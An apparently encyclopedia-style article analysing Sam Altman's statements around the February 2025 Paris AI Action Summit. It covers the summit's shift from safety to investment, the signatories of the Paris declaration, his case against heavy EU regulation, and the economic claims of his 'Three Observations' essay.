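# Sam Altman at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

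## How the Paris summit moved from safety to opportunity

Sam Altman is an American entrepreneur and the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He co-founded it in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. By February 2025 OpenAI was probably the best-known AI developer in the world. Its declared aim was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Altman defines loosely as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. On 21 January 2025 Altman stood beside President Donald Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, by the analyst and forecaster Peter Wildeford (2025), begins its list of the field's main players with OpenAI and its Stargate partners.

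Between 7 and 12 February 2025, Altman spoke on a panel in Berlin, published an op-ed in Le Monde and an essay called "Three Observations", held a public conversation in Paris and gave interviews. The occasion was the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February. It was the third in a series of international meetings. Governments had started the series to deal with the severe risks of advanced AI, but the French hosts shifted its focus to investment in AI and its use.

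### What Bletchley and Seoul had agreed

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It focused on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls the concerns that such models might make cyberattacks and bioweapons easier to develop, and that people might lose control of increasingly autonomous systems.

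Twenty-eight countries, including the US and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. The signatories held that "substantial risks may arise from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and promised risk-based policies. The news site Transformer quoted these key lines in *Leaked*, a week before the Paris summit. Giulia Torchio's *The Paris Summit* (2025) lists the Bletchley summit's practical results: the first AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test models, and an international scientific report on what frontier AI can do and what could go wrong.

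At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up more such institutes and link them in a network. China attended but did not join the pledge. AI companies, including OpenAI, made the Seoul commitments, under which each would publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing its models for dangerous abilities and deciding what to do about them. (OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework.) Governments agreed to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

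### What France did with the summit

Hadrien Pouget (2024) pointed out in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that South Korea had already dropped "safety" from the name of its summit and added innovation and inclusion as themes. Writing in July 2024, seven months before the Paris summit and well before Trump's re-election, Pouget also reported that France had made frontier risks a lower priority. A French government commission on AI, co-chaired by the summit's organiser Anne Bouverot, had largely dismissed those risks as hype. In its report, the commission also questioned the motives behind talk of danger, which could justify barriers to entry that would protect the leading firms, most of them American, including OpenAI.

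The shift from safety to opportunity began in Paris rather than Washington, though events in early 2025 sped it up. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who attended, names three causes in Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025): France's ambition to do more than regulate Californian companies, the movement for open-source AI, and the shock of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost.

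France renamed the meeting an "Action" summit and widened the agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety fell under trust. Laura Caroli writes in *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, that Britain admitted 100 people to Bletchley, while more than 1,000 came to Paris from over 100 countries. By Caroli's account, "action" meant adopting AI and bringing investment into the French AI sector.

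Safety was still discussed on the margins of the summit. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, presentations on security threats and company safety frameworks were held in hotels around the city, and the new International AI Safety Report, a study initiated at the Bletchley summit, was discussed in a back room. Yoshua Bengio, who had led the report, and Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, were among those who wanted more urgency.

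President Emmanuel Macron (2025) focused on investment and speed in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, his speech at the end of the first day. He told investors and founders that they had confirmed €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign sources, which matched recent American announcements relative to the size of each economy. He said France had 35 sites ready for data centres and surplus nuclear electricity, but lacked speed. Macron called the summit a "wake-up call" for Europe, which was "most of the time too slow", and said that it had to simplify its rules and "synchronize with the rest of the world".

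That was a call for less regulation, but it was vaguer than it sounds. Macron's examples were permits, market authorisations and clinical trials. He did not name the EU AI Act, the 2024 law that sets duties according to the risk of a use or a model, and in the same speech he promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* quotes him as saying at the summit, "We need these rules for AI to move forward."

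The €109 billion was a total of pledges. Wildeford noted that it was unclear how many years it covered or how the investors would spend it, while the largest American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion every year. The next day Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced a European total of €200 billion. Private companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and the other €50 billion was to come through the Commission.

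### What the Paris declaration contains

The summit closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), or Paris declaration, a short, non-binding text that covers only civil uses of AI. It sets six priorities: wider access to AI; AI that is open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy; innovation without market concentration; positive effects on work; sustainability; and international cooperation. It includes few concrete steps. Nine countries launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI, the International Energy Agency was to host an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of other observatories would study AI's effects on jobs.

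The Paris text covers risk much less than the Bletchley declaration did. The word "risks" occurs once, where the signatories undertake to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". The text does not mention loss of control, or misuse for weapons or cyberattacks. The signatories commend Bletchley and Seoul for their part in cooperation on safety and "note" the voluntary commitments that companies made there, but do not mention the thresholds that governments had promised to work on.

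Transformer's leaked draft, dated 30 January, drew fierce criticism before the summit opened. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, thought it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". In Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke of "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance group, was less harsh, calling the energy observatory an "important step forward" and the public-interest platform promising. The criticism did not change the text. The European Commission had already sent the final version to the member states on 4 February, and the text the leaders endorsed a week later was identical to the leak.

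### Who signed

Press reports give between 57 and 61 signatories, mostly because there are two official lists. The French presidency issued what seems to be the earlier one on 11 February. It has 73 entries, but Estonia appears twice, leaving 57 states and 15 other bodies, including the UN, the OECD, a consumer organisation, a university and one company, the AI platform Hugging Face. The other list, on the Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit (2025) text, adds Cambodia and drops nearly all the non-government bodies. Its 60 entries are 58 countries (counting the Vatican), the EU and the African Union Commission, and 60 is the best figure to use. Caroli's count of 61 matches neither list. The total may have changed during the day, since the presidency was saying that more countries could still join, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit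 declaration* (2025).

The list of signatories had grown since Bletchley, but six of the 28 Bletchley countries did not sign in Paris: the US, the UK and, according to Wildeford, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

Altman was not in a position to sign or refuse the declaration, which was a text for governments and international bodies. Only they appear on the 60-entry list. Hugging Face is on the longer list, so this restriction was not strictly applied at first, and Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* mentions "key industry players" who did not sign. But Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and France's Mistral are also missing from both lists, so OpenAI's absence does not show what Altman thought of the declaration.

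### Two refusals

A British government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed it because it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government denied that it was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". It had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

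Many people doubted Britain's stated reason for refusing to sign. In *Expert Comment*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attributed the refusal partly to alignment with the US and partly to an existing British preference for lighter rules than the EU's. Bradley had argued before the summit that if the Americans stayed out, Britain should seriously consider doing the same. But the stated reason fits what the government did next. Within days it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a remit that stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. Both motives could easily have played a part, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

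The American refusal is harder to pin down, because no American official seems to have explained it on the record. The Law Gazette reported that the US declined to set out its reasons. The rest is second-hand:

- An unnamed official from a signatory country, who was present for the talks, said that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*.
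- Politico, as heise online's *AI summit in Paris* relays it, traced the problem to the wording on "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI.
- The Times reported on the first day, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's account, that the US had demanded a text with no reference to existential risk (the risk that AI destroys humanity), to AI's environmental impact or to the United Nations.

The declaration met the first of those three demands but not the other two. It has a passage on AI and the environment, and it cites UN resolutions and the UN's Global Digital Compact with approval. Existential risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, so it cannot have been why the Americans didn't sign. The reports point to climate, inclusion and international bodies as the reasons. Vice President JD Vance did warn the summit against excessive regulation, and the Oxford scholars infer a link between that speech and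 the refusal, but the declaration is not binding and so puts no regulatory burden on American companies.

### Whether the change was a good one

Some of the people most worried about AI wanted countries to refuse to sign, so refusing did not prove indifference to safety. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged governments not to sign because the text was vague and unambitious. Wildeford was "glad the US and UK didn't sign it" and fully agreed with Britain's complaint about national security. He thought the summit had focused on the wrong subjects and split the Bletchley group by doing so. Others with similar concerns opposed the refusal. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact told the BBC that Britain was risking its "hard-won credibility" on safe AI. The trade body UKAI welcomed the refusal for commercial reasons, including the industry's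 need for energy and its ties with American partners.

Mark MacCarthy (2025), in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, makes a serious case that France was right to leave the Bletchley agenda behind. He argues that "AI safety" has always carried the idea of machines escaping control and wiping out humanity, and that this speculation distracts from three dangers that need managing now: amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, disinformation, and new kinds of cyberattack. On this view, the US and the UK should have signed the declaration, because their signatures would have made the change final. But of those three dangers, the declaration covers only disinformation, under the heading of information integrity. Weapons and cyberattacks were among the concerns at Bletchley, so governments that dropped that agenda also dropped them.

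Tasioulas and his colleagues had a different reason to welcome the shift. It moved attention from existential threats to sustainability, human rights, inclusion and above all the future of work. They still judged the summit a missed opportunity, because the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach to regulation. The declaration names all of those subjects but commits the signatories to very little on any of them. On work, the practical result is a network of observatories. Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose main worry is extreme risk, noted that talk of present-day harms was also "notably muted" in Paris.

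## Altman's argument against heavy regulation in Europe

Altman made his case to Europeans before the summit opened, on a panel at the Technical University of Berlin on Friday 7 February and in an op-ed in Le Monde the next day. He took a milder position in both than he had in May 2023. At that time, the EU AI Act was still a draft, and he told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the law. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

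### The Berlin panel

OpenAI organised the Berlin discussion jointly with the university and BIFOLD, an AI research institute there. OpenAI and BIFOLD also announced a research partnership, starting with free credits for the institute's scientists to use OpenAI's o3-mini model. According to BIFOLD's *The Age of AI* (2025), 1,200 people filled the hall and another 3,000 were on the waiting list.

When the AI Act came up, Altman said OpenAI would "comply with the law and respect the wishes of the European people". He acknowledged that different regulatory regimes have benefits, but warned of economic effects that would eventually be felt across society, as Black Belt News Network's *OpenAI's Altman warns EU regulation may hold Europe back* reports. He said that OpenAI wanted to deploy its products in Europe as quickly as in the rest of the world, and that it was in Europe's own interest not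 to fall behind.

Altman also said that he would love to build a European version of Stargate, but that such projects depended on the EU's regulations, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, which relays a Bloomberg report. He said Europeans would "have to decide how they want to set the rules". This was much milder than the 2023 threat, though it still implied that regulation would mean later launches and perhaps no data centres.

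OpenAI did launch some products late in Europe. It left the EU out of the December 2024 release of its video generator, Sora, but it also left out the UK, where the AI Act does not apply. Very little of the Act applied in February 2025. The first bans, on practices such as scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, had taken effect five days before the panel. The Act therefore can't have been the whole reason for the delays, although OpenAI may have been preparing for requirements that had not yet taken effect.

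### The op-ed in Le Monde

Le Monde's readers got a longer version of the argument. English-language reports translate it slightly differently, and the most detailed is Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of Paris AI Summit... Sam Altman Criticizes European AI Regulations*. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI raises productivity by giving people tools to solve complex problems. Altman's examples were better medical diagnoses, faster scientific research and help for students.
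2. Europe badly needs growth. Altman cited the September 2024 report on EU competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. Draghi called for €750–800 billion of new investment every year, along with radical reform. Altman put AI at the centre of the EU's "existential challenge".
3. Regulators' choices affect whether Europe gets this growth. They should think about what their decisions will do to future opportunities "while others are moving forward".
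4. France shows what works. It had invested in talent, research and computing, and its nuclear plants could supply AI with reliable low-carbon electricity. Altman recommended this strategy to other European countries, but said it "remains to be seen" whether the EU would adopt similar measures.
5. Europe must therefore leave people free to build. If it wants growth and jobs, it has to allow "innovators to innovate, builders to build and developers to develop", in the translation that Zawya's *Paris AI summit draws world leaders and CEOs eager for lighter regulation* gives.

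The New York Times's *Macron Pitches Lighter Regulation to Fuel A.I. Boom in Europe* (2025) quotes one more line: "The risk of inaction is too great to ignore."

### Does the conclusion follow?

Altman's conclusion requires a further premise, that EU rules do Europe more harm than good, and none of the reports show him arguing for it. If AI raises productivity and Europe needs growth, then Europe should want AI, but it doesn't follow that European rules are in the way. His third step adds only that regulators' decisions have consequences, some of which could be good. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic system sooner if the law requires the maker to test it.

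He could have borrowed that premise from Draghi. The Draghi report criticises the AI Act by name for putting extra requirements on general-purpose models above a set threshold of computing power, a group that includes OpenAI's best models. This is probably the best support available for Altman's case, and it comes from someone with no stake in OpenAI. But the Act had been in force for little more than a month when the report came out, so it cannot have caused the weak growth Draghi described. Lighter AI rules would also not by themselves supply the €750–800 billion in investment that Draghi found missing. There are other explanations for Europe's position as well. In Fortune's *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks* (2025), Vivienne Walt considers whether Europe's tech culture is what drives startups and talent away.

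France is weak evidence against EU rules because it is subject to them too. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, had pointed out the summer before that the AI Act applies to France, including its provisions on misuse and loss of control of powerful models. Most of what Altman admired in France came from national policy, such as funding research, training people and running nuclear reactors. Other member states could adopt the same policies, given enough money and time, without changing the Act.

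Altman might answer that France had done well before most of the Act applied, so its success doesn't show what the Act will do. That is true, but it also means France isn't evidence for his side. He could better reply that he never offered France as proof that EU rules do harm. According to Asia Business Daily, he recommended French policy and then doubted that the EU would match it, which is a complaint about ambition as much as about regulation. Macron also seems to have thought that national policy was not enough. Zawya reported that he was among the EU leaders who hoped the Act would be applied flexibly, to help European companies.

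A bigger weakness is that Altman argues in the op-ed for letting builders build but, as reported, names no provision he wanted to change. "Regulation" could mean the AI Act's duties on model developers, its bans, data protection law or the permits needed for a data centre. These have very different benefits and drawbacks. Faster permits would speed up construction without affecting how developers test dangerous models, whereas dropping the duties on developers would change that testing.

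Altman could fairly leave the details out of a short op-ed, since OpenAI had promised them separately. In a statement the day before, OpenAI (2025) said it would publish an "Economic Blueprint for Europe" with recommendations, after holding events in Paris, London and Brussels. But this meant Altman was asking Europeans to agree on a direction before they could see the proposals.

OpenAI also stood to gain from lighter regulation, since the "builders" Altman wanted to free were not only European. Germany was OpenAI's fifth-largest market, and the company was about to open an office in Munich. It had opened one in Paris in 2024, and its French customers included the drug maker Sanofi and the telecoms company Orange. The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models were due to start in August 2025, six months after the op-ed. They would apply to American companies selling in Europe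 as well as to France's Mistral.

Altman's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong. European companies that use OpenAI's models presumably want the new ones early too, and PYMNTS reports that European chief executives had been calling for their own Stargate since January. The interest matters most where Altman's word is the only evidence. His claim that a European Stargate depends on EU rules is an offer as well as a prediction, because OpenAI has a large say in whether it gets built.

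### What became of the AI Act

The EU loosened some of its plans for regulating AI. In the week of the summit, the European Commission moved to drop its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by AI. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as scheduled. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying other parts of the Act as part of a package of changes called the "Digital Omnibus". The European Parliament adopted the package's AI part in June 2026.

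The delays mainly affect high-risk uses of AI in fields such as hiring, education and policing. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the rules for most of these uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the deadline is August 2028. The duties on risk management, data and human oversight have not changed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

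OpenAI gained less from this delay than one might expect, because the extra time went to companies that build or use AI for sensitive purposes. The rules aimed most directly at developers like OpenAI were not delayed. The EU's AI Office still received its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. The obligation to tell people when they are dealing with an AI started the same day.

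The package simplified the obligations of smaller organisations but also tightened the rules on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, as Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, points out in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The changes have not satisfied everyone who shares Altman's view of the Act. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", giving Brussels more time without solving the problem.

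There is little reason to credit Altman with any of this, because Draghi, Macron, European companies and the American government were also pushing for lighter regulation. Lawmakers can postpone a rule because it does harm or because nobody is ready for it, so the delay doesn't settle whether he was right.

### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance made the American government's own case in a speech of about 15 minutes on 11 February, the second day of the summit. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), his main points were that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for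 American workers.

Vance noticed that the summit was already moving toward deregulation. In the transcript, he says "I like to see that deregulatory flavor" in the conversations there. Fox News (2025) quotes him as saying "I'd like to see", which changes his approval of an existing trend into a wish for one.

Vance warned Europe that the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments might be "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said "America cannot and will not accept that". He criticized by name two EU laws that predate the AI Act. He attacked the Digital Services Act for its rules on taking down content and policing misinformation, and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, for compliance costs that had led some small firms to block European users. He never named the AI Act, and his criticism of AI regulation was as general as Altman's.

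Altman and Vance held similar views on energy. Vance accused America's friends of deindustrialising and driving reliable power off their grids just when AI needed it. Altman had praised France for doing the opposite. In his best-known line, also about energy, Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance was suspicious of large AI companies as well as regulators. He said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already have an "incumbent advantage in the market". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company, but OpenAI was an obvious candidate, since Altman had called in 2023 for powerful models to be licensed.

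The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, calls Vance's claim false. He says OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all vehemently opposed the relevant regulations, and were even more hostile in private than in public. He counts Anthropic and Elon Musk as lukewarm supporters at best. Outsiders can't easily check what he says about private views, but the Le Monde op-ed fits his description better than Vance's, because in it the head of a leading AI company asked for less regulation. Vance's question is still a good one, and it applies equally to an incumbent that wants fewer rules.

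### What Altman praised

Altman brought up Vance's speech at the summit later that day, when someone asked what advice he had for people trying to get into the AI race. Fox News quotes him as saying that Vance had "said a lot of things that I really liked" and that one of them, "a point that he hit a few times", was the scale of the economic opportunity. Altman called Vance's expression "lightning in a bottle" a great phrase and said he had never seen a moment like this one, though the Industrial Revolution or the start of the internet might have been similar. He then talked about what companies could do with the new models.

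Altman specifically endorsed the size of the opportunity and a phrase for it. "A lot of things" covers more, but he didn't say what. In the quoted answer, he doesn't mention excessive regulation, the threat to foreign governments, the suspicion of incumbents or the line about hand-wringing. Fox's article places Vance's attack on regulation just before Altman's praise, which makes the praise look like support for deregulation in particular, but his words don't express that support.

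Altman took the image of catching lightning in a bottle from Vance's speech, where it was part of an argument for putting opportunity ahead of safety. In the transcript, Vance first concedes that concerns about safety do not all "go out the window, but focus matters", then says the focus now must be on the chance "to catch lightning in a bottle". Altman left out both the concession and the claim that opportunity should come first. He may have agreed with that claim, or he may simply have liked the image.

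Altman's silence on the rest of Vance's speech is weak evidence that he disagreed with it. The question was about business, so he had little reason to go through the speech point by point, and he had warned about European regulation himself days earlier. He also had good reason not to quarrel in public with an administration that was backing Stargate. Agreeing with Vance about incumbents would have meant casting doubt on his own earlier request for licensing.

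Altman passed over some remarks by Vance that were awkward for the case he had just made to Europeans. Vance promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips. Altman had urged Le Monde's readers to let builders build in Europe, and had told his Berlin audience that he would love to put a Stargate there. Both could happen if Europe gets large data centres and America keeps the largest, but Vance mostly offered Europe the role of a customer. The two men also differed on who should decide Europe's rules. Altman had said in Berlin that Europeans would set their own and OpenAI would obey them, while Vance told Europeans which rules America would not accept.

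## Altman's case for the economic opportunity of AI

Altman had already made his own case for AI's economic opportunity when he praised Vance in Paris for stressing its scale. He published the essay *Three Observations* on his personal blog on 9 February, the day after the Le Monde op-ed. The technology writer Siegler, in *Observations About Sam Altman's Observations*, thought it read like an official OpenAI post. Apart from a passage on safety and individual empowerment, the essay is mostly about what AI costs, what it is worth and who will gain from it.

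### The three claims

Altman makes three claims about the economics of AI:

1. A model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are chiefly computing power and data.
2. The cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and lower prices lead to much more use.
3. The socioeconomic value of linear gains in intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". Altman therefore sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future.

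Taken alone, the first claim is discouraging for investors. If I = log10(R), where I is intelligence and R is resources, then raising I from 3 to 6 takes a thousandfold increase in R, from 1,000 to 1,000,000. Raising I from 6 to 9 takes another thousandfold increase.

Whether that is worth paying for depends on how value grows with intelligence. Suppose value is exponential in intelligence, so that V = 10^(aI), where a is a constant. Since I = log10(R), V = R^a. A thousandfold increase in resources then multiplies value by about 32 if a is 0.5, by 1,000 if a is 1, and by about 32,000 if a is 1.5. So value that grows exponentially with intelligence can justify ever larger investments, but only if a is high enough.

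Super-exponential value would eventually outgrow any power of the spending, though not necessarily soon. If V = 10^(I²/10), for example, a thousandfold increase in resources from I = 3 to I = 6 raises value only about 500-fold. The next thousandfold increase, from I = 6 to I = 9, raises it about 32,000-fold. Even an investor who accepts Altman's third claim would need to know where on such a curve the industry is now.

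Altman supports the first claim with scaling laws and the second with a price example, but he gives no evidence for the third. Scaling laws describe how a model's errors in predicting text shrink as developers add computing power and data. They don't measure how much money the improvement is worth. Altman also never gives a unit of intelligence. If intelligence simply means the logarithm of resources, the first claim is true by definition and the case for investing depends on the third.

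Altman compares AI to the transistor, whose gains are "very widely distributed" while few people think about transistor companies. If AI follows that pattern, it could enrich the world and still disappoint its investors. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* suggests that the essay is partly "a soothing pill for investors" after DeepSeek's new model caused AI shares to fall sharply.

### Do prices fall tenfold a year?

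Altman compares his second claim, a tenfold change each year, with Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. Moore's law works out to about 1.6-fold a year, or fourfold over three years, while tenfold a year compounds to a thousandfold over the same period.

As evidence, he writes that the price per token "dropped about 150x" between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. (Tokens are the pieces of words that developers use to measure and price a model's work.) OpenAI's list prices fell far less. OpenAI's *Pricing* (2023) gives GPT-4's price in the month it came out, VentureBeat reported the GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini prices in July 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o* page gives the later, lower price. The last two rows come from OpenAI's price list in late 2026.

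| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Times cheaper than GPT-4 (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | $30 | $60 | – |
| GPT-4o, July 2024 | $5 | $15 | 6 / 4 |
| GPT-4o, later price | $2.50 | $10 | 12 / 6 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 | 200 / 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra, late 2026 | $10 | $50 | 3 / 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna, late 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 300 / 120 |

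Altman probably had GPT-4o mini in mind, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024. For a customer who sends four tokens for every one received, a million tokens cost $36 on GPT-4 and $0.24 on GPT-4o mini, which is 150 times less. The model is a reasonable example of the same level of AI getting cheaper, at least for chat. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), reports that users preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's. But a 150-fold fall in 16 months is about 43-fold a year, so the price in the corrected example fell faster than under Altman's own rule.

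Studies of the price of a fixed level of AI performance find declines on roughly the scale Altman described, but their estimates vary widely. Epoch AI measured declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch doubted that the fastest declines, all recent, would last. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year, with about threefold due to better algorithms rather than cheaper hardware and competition. The threefold estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives it a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8 and notes that it rests on two benchmarks and a small set of open models over a short time. Tenfold a year is therefore a reasonable round figure, near the bottom of Epoch's range and at the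 top of the range in *The Price of Progress*.

The price of the best available AI has followed a very different trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that running frontier models was getting 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The mid-tier rate is no faster than Moore's law as Altman states it. Du's figures don't contradict Altman's, since a mid-tier model in 2026 can do much more than one from 2023, but they are closer to what a business pays if it keeps upgrading. A customer who wants GPT-6 Astra pays almost as much per token of output as GPT-4's first customers did.

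Altman was right that lower prices would greatly increase use, so much that it became a problem for his customers. In Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'*, he describes a complaint he had begun to hear from companies: "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1." The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the cost of running models will be a lasting burden because users pay it for every task. Epoch AI replied that the burden may not last, since the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. Both can be right if people keep moving on to harder tasks.

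### The conversation at Station F

Altman made the case on Tuesday 11 February at Station F, a startup campus in a converted railway building in Paris. Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, interviewed him on stage, according to thomasyeddou in *The Campus*. The interview was part of the summit's Business Day. In *AI Action Summit Comes to STATION F*, the campus's director, Varza (2025), described Business Day as part of the official agenda, although guests needed a separate invitation.

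The heads of state and government held their plenary session the same day at the Grand Palais, but the coverage shows no sign that Altman gave a speech there. Several outlets placed his remarks simply "at the summit", but the lines that Fox News quoted about a moment he had never seen before also appear in Malay Mail's *'We have a mission': Altman says OpenAI 'not for sale'* (2025), an AFP report that places them at a business event on the sidelines. Altman also mixed with the leaders, and a photograph in Fortune (2025) shows him talking with Macron that day.

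Business Today's *Sam Altman on sci-fi, AGI, and why he's not Googling anymore* (2025) gives the fullest account of the conversation. Altman said OpenAI had a model that could perform a "low single-digit percentage" of all economic tasks, and he expected the next big advances in reasoning, in agents that carry out long tasks on their own, and in science. He praised France as the only country that builds aircraft, trains and nuclear plants "all at world-class levels", and planned to expand OpenAI's Paris office.

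Altman advised businesses to use AI to cut costs, since 50 cents of computing could do work worth $500 or more. With software engineering agents, for example, a company could do "way more with way less" (Fox News, 2025). He also suggested building new products around AI. He thought too many people were still planning for "last year's AI", which was much more limited.

Much of the press was more interested in Elon Musk. The day before, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. Altman, who had co-founded the company with Musk, replied on X with an offer to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, and spent Tuesday repeating that OpenAI was not for sale. He told Axios that Musk had been trying to take control for a long time and called the bid "this week's episode" (*OpenAI is not for sale, CEO Sam Altman says*, 2025). According to the BBC's *'We are not for sale,' ChatGPT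 boss says after Musk bid*, Musk's offer was well below the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI the previous October.

### Fifty cents for $500

Altman had posted the figure of 50 cents for $500 about a week earlier, around the launch of deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The figure implies a thousandfold return on the cost of computing alone, but customers pay for more than computing. The first subscribers paid $200 a month for 100 queries, or $2 per query if they used them all.

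Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *We're in Deep Research* that if a report is worth $500, the main burden is deciding what you want, writing the request and reading the result. Checking the report also takes time. An early user he quotes tried the tool in a specialist field and found about 90% of the report coherent and 10% nonsense that a non-expert could not have spotted. If an expert on $100 an hour spends two hours checking a $500 report, the return is about 2.5 to one, which is still good but far below a thousand to one.

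### A share of all economic tasks

The "single-digit percentage" estimate also first appeared in a post about deep research, where Altman called it a "very approximate vibe", according to Every's *Does OpenAI's Deep Research Put Me Out of a Job?* (2025). At Station F he put the figure in the "low" single digits, and Business Today's account of his remarks does not include this caveat.

The claim is hard to test because Altman never explained what he was counting. A share of the world's tasks could mean a share of the different kinds of task, of the hours people spend on them or of the wages they earn. The publication Every used 5% as an example and treated each task as a job, which gave it 8.2 million American workers. That goes too far, since most jobs combine many tasks, and a system that can do a few of them doesn't replace the worker. Altman made a similar point in September 2025, when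 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that it was more useful to talk about percentages of tasks than of jobs. By then his figure was as much as 40% of today's tasks by the end of the decade, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman says AI could replace 40% of human tasks by 2030* (2025).

Two tests from October 2025 seem to give conflicting results on what AI could do by then. *GDPval*, an OpenAI study (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), used tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experts compared the models' work with professionals' work without knowing which was which. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, came within a few percentage points of parity (Fortune, 2025). *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for. The best agent's work was at least as good as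 a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the jobs. The GDPval tasks were pieces of professional work, while the index used whole projects. An agent could do most of the tasks in a project well and still score nothing because one serious mistake spoiled the rest.

The 2.5% matches Altman's "low single-digit" figure only by coincidence. The index score is a success rate on a sample of freelance projects that people can do remotely, whereas Altman was talking about a share of the whole economy. The index leaves out nursing, building, driving and nearly everything else done in person, along with the parts of office work that depend on knowing a company for years. If projects like these made up, for illustration, a tenth of all paid work, 2.5% of them would be 0.25% of the economy.

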